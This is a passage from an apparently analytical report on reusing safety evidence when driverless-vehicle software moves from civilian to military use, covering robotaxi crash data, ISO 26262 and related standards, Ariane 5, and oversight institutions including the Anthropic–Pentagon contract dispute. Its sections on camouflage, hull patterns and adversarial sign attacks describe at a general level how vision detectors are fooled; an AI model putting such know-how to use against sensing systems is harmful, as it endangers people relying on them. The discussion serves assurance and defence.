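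Her main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it moved to the kerb. Its camera had detected her and its accelerometers had registered the impact, but the software no longer took her into account.

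Designers had foreseen only the two smaller categories, which make up 17% of the crashes. The other 83% involved kinds of failure that emerged once the cars were on real streets. Cummings argues that governments that test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover the equivalent failures. She wants countries to build physical test ranges and share the costs and results. She points out that airlines shared accident reports when they introduced more automation in the 1990s, whereas self-driving companies keep what they learn to themselves.

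Simulation is still useful for testing combinations of conditions. Coley and colleagues observe that complex systems tend to fail when several things coincide, such as bad weather, an odd manoeuvre by another driver and a sensor near its limits. Such combinations are rare on real roads and hard to stage, but a computer can run millions of them. They also want the simulator checked against real observations. However, a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include, so it is better at exploring combinations of known conditions than at finding the unknown hazards that SOTIF addresses. Trials on a physical range can produce surprises, but only slowly, and they use friendly soldiers in place of a real enemy.

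Cummings also warns against generative AI in weapons. She bases this partly on how GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024 performed, which is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Her case for physical testing doesn't depend on that evidence.

### What the crash records of driverless fleets add

Cummings reports shares of crashes, not crash rates. A car that avoids nearly every other kind of crash will have a high share of rear-end collisions, even if it has fewer of them than human drivers do.

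The latest data from Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, show this pattern. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about 180 crashes in which somebody reported an injury, and 88 of these, nearly half, were front-to-rear. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, but only a sixth of their injury crashes would have been of this type. The proportion is higher for Waymo because its other crashes have become rare. For example, its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Overall, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

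These are the company's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's research on crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes a human driver would typically have reported to the police, and kept 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that they also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, which suggests that in most of their remaining front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit the Waymo car.

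Cummings's data cover several companies in 2023, so Waymo's later results don't refute her findings about the others. Nobody can calculate crash rates for those companies because, as IIHS points out, only Waymo publishes its mileage. A company can also have a low injury rate despite the kind of systematic failure that concerns her. Waymo had to recall its software because its cars kept driving around stopped school buses, a problem that injury statistics would not have revealed because nobody was hurt.

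The two sets of results diverge by city.

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |

San Francisco has one of the weaker results in the first column and the best in the second. The columns measure different kinds of crash over different periods, and Streetsblog USA cautions that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The percentages also depend heavily on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the rate for human drivers is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. An army given a figure such as "90% fewer" should therefore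 ask for the underlying rates.

The record also lacks some of the evidence an army would most need. It excludes freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cities get no appreciable snow, and robotaxis don't drive off-road. Because the record includes no driving in these conditions, it puts no upper limit on the failure rate in them. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell, by 82%, and that this measure doesn't depend on whether anyone is aboard.

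Waymo's 271 million miles are slightly fewer than the 275 million miles without a death in the RAND table, and the company says it has not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The total also combines many software versions. Waymo judges each new version through its safety case and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

Waymo's crash rates also come from cars that can contact a remote human agent by radio when they meet something confusing. Cummings says that no company operates an actual self-driving car, because all of them rely on such help. Waymo disagrees and cites an independent audit, but it also says that remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Whichever is right, the crash rates are weaker evidence about a convoy whose radios an enemy is jamming.

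### Camouflage, disguise and altered signs

An opponent can also change what the sensors see, most simply with ordinary military camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors at the Dutch research organisation TNO on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested them on 303 pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Performance dropped substantially, even though most of the pictures were close-ups in which a person could plainly see a vehicle. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

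The team then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and correctly labelling objects, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral covers the gain was only 4.4 points, and it required tuning the image editor on real examples. Developers can therefore recover some of the performance lost to known camouflage, but the opponent chooses the camouflage and will presumably prefer the kind that retraining helps with least.

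*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied cameras that guard ports against uncrewed attack boats. In digital tests, printed patterns on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts. The patterns worked less often when their designer knew less about the camera's software. None of the 420 configurations tested made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless.

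The 29% is nevertheless a poor measure of the danger. If radar tracks a boat that the camera doesn't see, the mismatch raises an alarm, so hiding from the camera gains the attacker little. A boat disguised as a fishing vessel causes no mismatch, and its builder doesn't need to know anything about the software. If such disguises fool the camera, they matter more than the most sophisticated attack in the study. Reifschneider did not test this but assumed it, because attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage.

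The proposed defence is to check whether a vessel moves like the type it appears to be. In simulated attacks heading straight for the port, this check flagged 94% to 95% of boats posing as pleasure craft. Combined with a second check on speed, it also flagged 12.3% of genuine pleasure craft, so a port would have to investigate about 123 of every 1,000 that visit. The defence does not make the camera harder to fool, but it limits what an attacker can do afterwards. An attacker who imitates ordinary traffic closely enough will escape both checks, but will have to approach more slowly.

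Research on cars gives a reason not to overstate the threat from such attacks. A 2025 survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, describes several patterns designed to hide vehicles from detectors and notes how important this is for military use. Most such work targets detectors in a laboratory, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some succeeded every time against particular functions, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it briefly is not enough.

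An attack's success rate applies to the whole system tested, including its radar and its memory of what it detected moments earlier. A military customer who takes only the recognition network from a car with this kind of memory loses the protection the memory provided.

### Why road standards treat attackers separately

Civilian engineers deal with attackers mainly through a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, which ISO and the engineering society SAE International published in 2021. They treat attacks separately because attacks are harder to predict than hazards such as low sun or worn-out memory chips. Those hazards do not react to a vehicle's design, so engineers can estimate how often they will occur. An attacker may give up when a developer fixes a weakness, or look for another one, and a little-known method of attacking a car may spread across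 the internet within a week.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of how often it happens. They list what an attacker might want to compromise and how, and rate the possible harm to safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy. They then trace the steps an attack would require. One way to rate feasibility is to estimate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to the vehicle that the attack would need. Engineers combine the harm and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the developer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

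An army could use this method unchanged, but it could not reuse a car maker's ratings. Suppose an attack on a truck's braking software would take a team of specialists six months and require a vehicle they could take apart. A car maker might reasonably rate its feasibility as very low. A hostile state has the specialists and the time, and may capture a truck in the first week of a war. The risk value for the same attack on the same software could therefore rise from near the bottom of the scale to the top.

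Physical deception is hard to place in this division. ISO/SAE 21434 covers threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, but someone who props a painted board beside the road hasn't broken into any of them. SOTIF excludes deliberate abuse. UL 4600 does cover physical attacks on sensors, so a developer who follows it has to consider the painted board. If a developer follows only the other standards, the safety engineers and the security team could each assume the other is handling it.

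### What adversarial tests can and cannot show

In adversarial testing, a team of specialists tries to make the system fail. One success is enough to refute a claim. If the safety case for an autonomous truck includes the claim that nobody can stop the truck with simple materials, and the team stops it with a bedsheet, the claim is false no matter how many millions of miles the truck has driven.

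A lack of successes is much harder to interpret. Suppose a team tries 200 tricks once each and none of them works. The 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1.5%, but only for tricks chosen the same way the team chose its own, and an enemy doesn't choose at random. Suppose one of the 200 would work 80% of the time and the others never would, but the team's single try of that one happened to fail. The average success rate over all the tricks is 0.4%, but an enemy who finds the one that works can stop four trucks out of five.

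Dong and colleagues draw a related distinction between debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, and assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Adversarial testing is a form of debug testing. Finding 50 ways to fool one detector and five ways to fool another does not show that the first is less reliable in normal traffic, because the team testing the second may have had less time.

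A claim based on adversarial testing therefore has to describe the attackers. A test can show, for example, that four specialists who knew the type of network, but not its parameters, failed to fool a detector in three weeks, and a buyer can judge that claim. No test can show that nobody can fool the detector. In the hull-pattern results, the same kind of attack succeeded less often when the attackers knew less about the camera, so the claim should state what the attackers knew. It also needs a date and a software version, because retraining can open new weaknesses and opponents keep learning.

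Failures found in this way transfer between civilian and military users better than clean records do. If an army's testers find that a certain pattern of netting makes the truck's software miss a person, civilian trucks that run the same software probably have the same weakness. Their owners can then judge whether such netting is likely to appear on a highway. But the army has to tell the developer about the failure first, and it has good reason to keep the method secret because it works against the army's own trucks.

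## Rules for reusing safety evidence

ISO 26262 already has rules for carrying safety evidence from one system to another, because car makers have long bought chips, brake controllers and operating systems from suppliers who did not know which vehicle their product would go into. These rules suit parts that depend on a short list of conditions, such as temperature and supply voltage. A learned component also depends on the data it receives, so the rules help only to the extent that someone can describe that data.

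### Components developed out of context

Normally a vehicle maker analyses the hazards of a whole vehicle and passes the resulting safety requirements to its suppliers. A supplier that is not designing for a particular vehicle can instead develop what ISO 26262 calls a safety element out of context. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier replaces the missing information with justified assumptions, for example about the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and timing, and derives its requirements from them. The supplier then hands over the component, its evidence and a list of assumptions of use.

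The evidence does not support a safety claim about a particular vehicle until somebody has checked that list of assumptions. The chip maker Renesas describes this as establishing the validity of the assumptions during integration. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip's documentation, gives the job to the system integrator, who must verify and fulfil every assumption. Suppose the evidence for a brake controller is based on the assumption that the wheel sensors send a message every 10 milliseconds, but an army truck's sensors send one every 15. An engineer can find the mismatch by comparing two documents, then speed up the messages or ask the supplier for new evidence.

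The procedure is awkward even for conventional parts. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes the difficulties in a typical supply chain, where the vehicle maker, its direct supplier and a chip company each do part of the safety work.

A pedestrian detector is harder still, because nobody can fully specify what it has to recognise. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* nevertheless suggests that the out-of-context procedure could help organise the development of perception software while the rest of the driving function is unknown. Salay and colleagues see detailed data requirements as a partial substitute for the missing specification, and a supplier could describe that data in its assumptions of use.

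Suppose a supplier promises that its detector misses at most 1% of people. In tests, it missed 0.3% of people who were standing or walking and 5% of those who were crouching or lying down. If a share s of the people it meets are crouching or lying down, then:

overall miss rate = 0.3% × (1 − s) + 5% × s

The miss rate stays within 1% as long as s is below about 14.9%. The supplier can therefore state an assumption that no more than 14% of the people in the vehicle's path will be crouching or lying down. A buyer can check this by counting people in recordings from its own routes. If 30 of 300 are in these postures, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 13%, and the promised rate holds. Among soldiers taking cover, the share might be 40%. The same detector would then miss about 2.2% of people, more than twice the promised rate.

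This works only because the supplier split its results by posture. If it had published only the average, the buyer would not have known what to count. The list also covers only the differences somebody has thought of. If the detector struggles with people in wet ponchos and nobody has tested it on them, a buyer can confirm every assumption on the list and still be wrong about the miss rate.

### The proven-in-use argument

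ISO 26262 allows a proven-in-use argument for parts that were in service before the standard existed and may have been used in millions of cars. The argument relies on field data in place of some of the development work the standard would otherwise require. The part and its conditions of use must be identical, or very nearly so, to those of a product already in service. The worked example in ISO (2012), from the standard's first edition, defines the candidate part, analyses what has changed and then covers the target values for its service record.

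The target depends on the ASIL. An incident here means a failure that could have violated a safety goal, whether or not anybody was hurt.

| ASIL | Incident rate must be below | Hours needed if there are no incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 per 10 million hours | 12 million |
| B or C | 1 per 100 million hours | 120 million |
| D | 1 per billion hours | 1.2 billion |

The hours come from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, but ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence instead of 95%, so the 3 becomes 1.2. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would reach the ASIL D figure in three years. Driverless fleets have run for far fewer hours. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours, just short of the ASIL A figure even if there had been no incidents.

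A developer who retrains a network also cannot add the hours logged before retraining to those logged after without evidence that the change makes no difference to safety. Gathering that evidence would require most of a new assessment.

A developer could freeze the network and accumulate operating hours, but the conditions of use would still have to match. In *Proven In Use* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black warn that software can leave its familiar conditions in subtle ways, such as when a sensor produces unusual values or an unrelated program uses up the computer's memory. The argument also has to cover rare but expected events. Where conditions might drift, they ask developers to explain their response, such as detecting the change automatically or restricting where the system operates.

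For a learned component, "comparable conditions" needs a numerical definition. One candidate is the ratio used earlier to apply a freight company's failure rate to an army, which is the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the new use than in the old. If this ratio is no more than 2, the upper limit on the failure rate can at most double, provided that the rate within each situation stays the same. The ratio for the freight record was 40, and few engineers would call such conditions comparable.

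The argument also covers less than a buyer might expect. ISO 26262 does not treat a miss in low sun as a malfunction, so a supplier could show that the detector's chip and program are proven in use without counting such misses.

Engineers have also criticised the rules for conventional parts. In a German dissertation on proven-in-use arguments in the car industry, Schlummer (2012) developed an alternative procedure that accounts for how a part has behaved in the field, and tried it on a real automotive example. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* also lists qualification of software components as a route for reusing existing software. This involves testing the software against its specification, which is the usual difficulty with learned components.

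### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

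Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, this allowed the launch team to restart it without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

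The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never came near that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The conversion failed, and the unit running the software shut itself down. Its backup, running identical software, had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

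Engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three alone, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that these three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. But they didn't record the reason in the source code, and the mass of project documents effectively hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

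The Ariane 5 project had several chances to catch the error. The partners agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The project had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated critical equipment like this.

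Besides reuse, the specification contributed to the failure by requiring the unit to shut down after any software error. The designers wrote this rule for random hardware faults, which a healthy backup can cover. If the unit had carried on with its best estimate, the rocket might have survived.

The board recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software, state every restriction on the use of equipment and include trajectory data in the specifications and tests. These steps closely resemble the check on a component developed out of context. They were easier for Ariane than they would be for a neural network, because the missing assumption concerned one number with a known limit and the software reported an error when the number exceeded it. A neural network detector that receives unfamiliar images will usually return a wrong answer without reporting an error.

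### Modular safety cases

A modular safety case splits the argument into a separate case for each part of the system, such as the camera, the detector and the brakes. Each case states what its part guarantees and what it depends on. Engineers then match each dependency to a guarantee from another module. Wagner and Carlan recommend an interface of this kind between the case for an "autonomous driver" and the case for the vehicle that carries it. Besides assumptions and guarantees about performance, the interface would record which failures the engineers considered and which standards they followed.

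A detector's safety case may depend on the camera supplying a sharp image 15 times a second, which the camera's own safety case guarantees. An army that fits a different camera then needs a new safety case for the camera, but it can reuse the detector's case unchanged if the new camera's case also guarantees those images.

With a learned component, matching the stated guarantee may not be enough. The new camera may deliver equally sharp images at the same rate but render colours slightly differently from the camera that took the training images. If the detector relied on those colours, it will miss more people, even though both modules meet their stated terms. Adding colour to the interface would fix this, but someone first has to discover that colour matters.

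A guarantee can also cover the wrong quantity. For example, a supplier may give its backup sensor's detection rate for all people, when the vehicle's safety case depends on the rate for people the main detector misses. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in production, gives the general reason for caution: accidents often come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified.

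The assumption about posture is also a problem because no module can guarantee how many people will be crouching. That depends on where the vehicle goes and who is there, so the dependency remains unresolved until an operator commits to a particular use. A freight operator can estimate the number from recordings of the route, but in a war the other side can change it.

### Arguments written for more than one domain

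Three groups have tried to write safety arguments that engineers can use in different domains. Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard wrote templates for Dstl that are intended for defence users, although most of the guidance applies to any autonomous system. They reused the general structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and followed a common practice in British defence of showing separately that a system is safe when it enters service and that it will remain safe.

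Bloomfield and colleagues designed their templates with two systems in mind, a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, "not marsh or minefields". Both have only passive defences, such as armour, so safety seldom conflicts with military need. The templates leave out the ethics and legality of autonomous warfighting, so they cover the military uses that most resemble civilian ones. At two workshops, specialists from the defence ministry, Dstl, Germany and the United States looked for defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might fail. In February 2021, applying the templates to a specific vehicle was still a next step.

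The framework from Edge Case Research combines the hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E with performance indicators and independent assessment from UL 4600, engineering rigour from ISO 26262, the validation of driving algorithms from SOTIF, and safety management from the US aviation regulator. It covers road vehicles, although the company also assesses defence systems. Wagner and Carlan show that the main claims in Aurora's and Waymo's published frameworks fit within theirs. This tests the framework's coverage only on paper, and in 2024 they still described applying it to particular uses as future work.

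York's work has had the most practical use. It consists mainly of AMLAS, for learned components, and SACE, for the whole autonomous system, and the case for the component links into the case for the system. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers have applied AMLAS to detecting wildfires from satellites, emergency braking for pedestrians and software that advises doctors on treating sepsis. People who did not help develop AMLAS carried out the braking study. None of these examples is military.

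SACE matters more for moving a complete vehicle, but there was less experience with it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of two physically identical humanoid robots, one working in a retirement home and the other in a factory. The robots face different hazards and need different safety measures. SACE therefore begins with an explicit model of the operating domain, much like a vehicle's operational design domain. The latest edition, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026), shows how much the level of detail matters. A model that lists "doors" but ignores what they are made of will miss the translucent ones, which a lidar may not detect. But if the model lists every detail, there are too many combinations to analyse.

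SACE, York's approach, takes its definition of a safety case from the British defence standard, so a defence supplier would find the format familiar. But it covers one autonomous system at a time and does not explicitly address several working together, as trucks in a convoy might. It also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In July 2026, Hawkins and colleagues were still planning the case studies to provide fuller examples.

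### Keep, retest or drop

Engineers can check whether each claim in an existing safety case is reusable. They list the conditions that the claim relies on, including any that nobody wrote down, and compare them with the new use. If the conditions still hold, they keep the claim. If the conditions do not hold, or nobody knows whether they do, the engineers ask whether new tests could re-establish the claim, and they drop it if no practicable test could.

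Applied to the inertial unit before the first Ariane 5 flight, the test would have given all three answers:

| Claim about the unit | Situation on Ariane 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It withstands the physical environment of a launch | Equipment tests had gone beyond the conditions expected | Keep |
| Its software can handle the values it will meet in flight | Horizontal velocity builds up five times faster | Retest on the new trajectory; the unit fails, so correct it and test again |
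| Its record on Ariane 4 shows that it is reliable | No Ariane 4 flight had followed such a trajectory | Drop |

Often nobody will know whether a condition for reusing a learned component's safety evidence holds, and engineers should then treat that condition as failed. An army that has never counted how many people crouch in front of its vehicles cannot keep a claim about the detector's miss rate just because nothing contradicts it. A contract that permits use outside the supplier's assumptions does not provide evidence for the claim either.

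Retesting works best for claims low in the argument. An army needs about 300 representative encounters without a miss to show that a detector misses at most 1% of people in new surroundings. But it needs 30 million km without a collision to show by driving alone that a truck hits at most one person in 10 million km. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that tests alone cannot provide very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how a system works inside. Engineers rarely understand a neural network that well. The army may therefore have to base the collision claim on something easier to understand, such as a simple monitor that stops the truck, or make a weaker claim about a slower truck.

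A dropped claim may still be true, but no higher claim in the argument can rely on it. Engineers have to trace the higher claims that did and find other support for them, or restrict how the system is used. Wagner and Carlan want software to do this tracing automatically whenever the system or its evidence changes, although they admit that it takes a great deal of work to set up. Automatic tracing would be useful here because a retest can lead developers to change the component. If the detector fails on crouching soldiers and its developers retrain it on pictures of them, the result is a different network, and the claims that the army had kept for the old one have to go through the test again.

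## Who checks the case and enforces its limits

Sorting claims into those to keep, retest or drop is useful only if the person doing it is free to drop one. An engineer who has promised a delivery date has a reason to conclude that a doubtful assumption still holds. An assurance method therefore also depends on institutions that let someone outside the project see the argument, look for defeaters, and stop or restrict the system when one succeeds. When software moves from a freight company to an army, most of the outsiders who could do this for road use no longer have that role, and the officials who take over usually want the system themselves.

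### Checks on a driverless truck

UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. But the developer picks and pays the assessor, and can put a vehicle on the road despite a bad report because no law requires an American company to follow the standard. Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve this problem, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case showed.

Once the truck is in service, regulators learn about it mainly from crashes. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description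 of what happened, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. These are the details another user of the software would most want. The order covers only crashes, so the Waymo cars' failure to stop for school buses would not by itself have required a report.

Crash reporting also depends on the company's honesty. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The agency fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, and the company admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report.

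A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA and must fix it free of charge. If the company refuses, the agency can order a recall. When the defect is in a learned component, the remedy is often retraining, and the company can install the new network without NHTSA's approval.

Lawsuits add some pressure, because an injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents, including the safety case. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which its driver-assistance system was on. Many claims, however, end in confidential settlements, and other developers learn nothing from them.

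Little of this applies once the truck enters military service. The reporting order covers only publicly accessible roads in the United States, so it excludes crashes on a training range or a foreign supply route. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, soldiers generally cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service. A 1988 decision also protects the supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a developer an incentive to hand over an honest list of assumptions. The protection is wider in combat. After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, passengers' families sued companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system, and an appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992.

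### Reviews by the state that wants the weapon

A state that wants to use a weapon also decides whether that use is allowed. Government lawyers carry out the Article 36 review and seldom publish the result, and no international standard specifies how to test the weapon or what error rate to accept. One country could limit a tank-hunting munition to open desert while another approved the same munition for farmland, and no outsider could compare their reasons. Minor (2016), in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, saw a high risk of such inconsistency and concluded that national reviews cannot replace international rules. Minor was writing for a group that campaigns for those rules, but the inconsistency should worry anyone who relies on an ally's review.

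The United States adds the senior review under Directive 3000.09, but outsiders cannot tell how often it is used. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed it. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, either no programme had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. When campaigners asked about the review's record in January 2023, the Pentagon declined to discuss specific weapons. No later official count appears to be public.

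An innocent explanation may be that the directive does not cover research and experiments, so a weapon can spend years in trials before the question of senior review arises. But the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects is broad. The policy analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defensive. An army could therefore arm a driverless supply truck, keep an operator watching it, and never have to show the senior officials how its sensors performed.

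Even when a weapon needs the review, the deputy secretary of defense may waive most of it for urgent military need. A law passed in December 2025, included in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, though part of it may be classified. The requirement also covers any successor directive, so the pending rewrite cannot abolish it. But if the new directive exempts more weapons from review, fewer will need waivers and Congress will receive fewer notices.

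Congress also relies on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the services' tests and reports its own conclusions to lawmakers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46, saying many of its functions were redundant. Arms Control Today reported that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, while a Senate draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The services would still run their own tests, but they also buy the systems, and the staff cut leaves fewer people outside the services to challenge their results.

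### The case for keeping reviews secret and in-house

Governments have good reasons not to publish this work. An enemy who read that a recogniser misses tanks under foliage would cover its tanks with foliage. Some of the evidence is also secret, because testers need intelligence about an opponent's decoys and jammers to imitate them. An assessor without a security clearance would have to judge the weapon on only its easier tests.

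Defenders of in-house review can also point to command responsibility. A commander who orders an attack is legally responsible for it and an outside assessor is not, so it seems wrong to let the assessor make the final decision. A Pentagon official made a related point in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

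Operational security justifies withholding results from the public, but not from a cleared expert who doesn't work for the buyer. The argument from command responsibility is right that commanders should decide, but they rely on error rates that other people measured. If those people work for the programme and have rounded the figures in its favour, the commander is responsible for the decision without knowing the real error rates, and so needs an independent check more than anyone.

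### "Any lawful use"

A developer often knows the limits of its evidence better than any reviewer, and may want to write them into the contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which might well include driving software. If a truck's safety case assumes that the truck is unarmed, the army could lawfully mount a launcher on it under such a clause, although the safety evidence would not cover that use.

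The clause led to an open conflict with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. Amodei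 opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, even where current law allowed it. More testing could in principle remove the first objection but not the second, which does not depend on how well the model works.

The Pentagon held that accountable officials, not suppliers, decide how to fight within the law. It also feared that a company with these objections might change the model or let it stop working during an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, but Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful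 operations".

After Anthropic refused the clause in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations.

| | Federal district court, California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A narrower procurement statute | A broader supply-chain law of 2018 |
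| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Could Anthropic interfere with the model? | It has no access to a model already deployed in a national security system | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company for its criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |

Both results can stand because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute. The majority called it "deeply sobering" that over-constrained models might shut down during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on use.

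On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Vincent (2026) described how far the removal had got by September (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

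### Who can enforce a limit

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude as purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A truck developer's assumption that its trucks are unarmed would be just as weak once they were inside a base.

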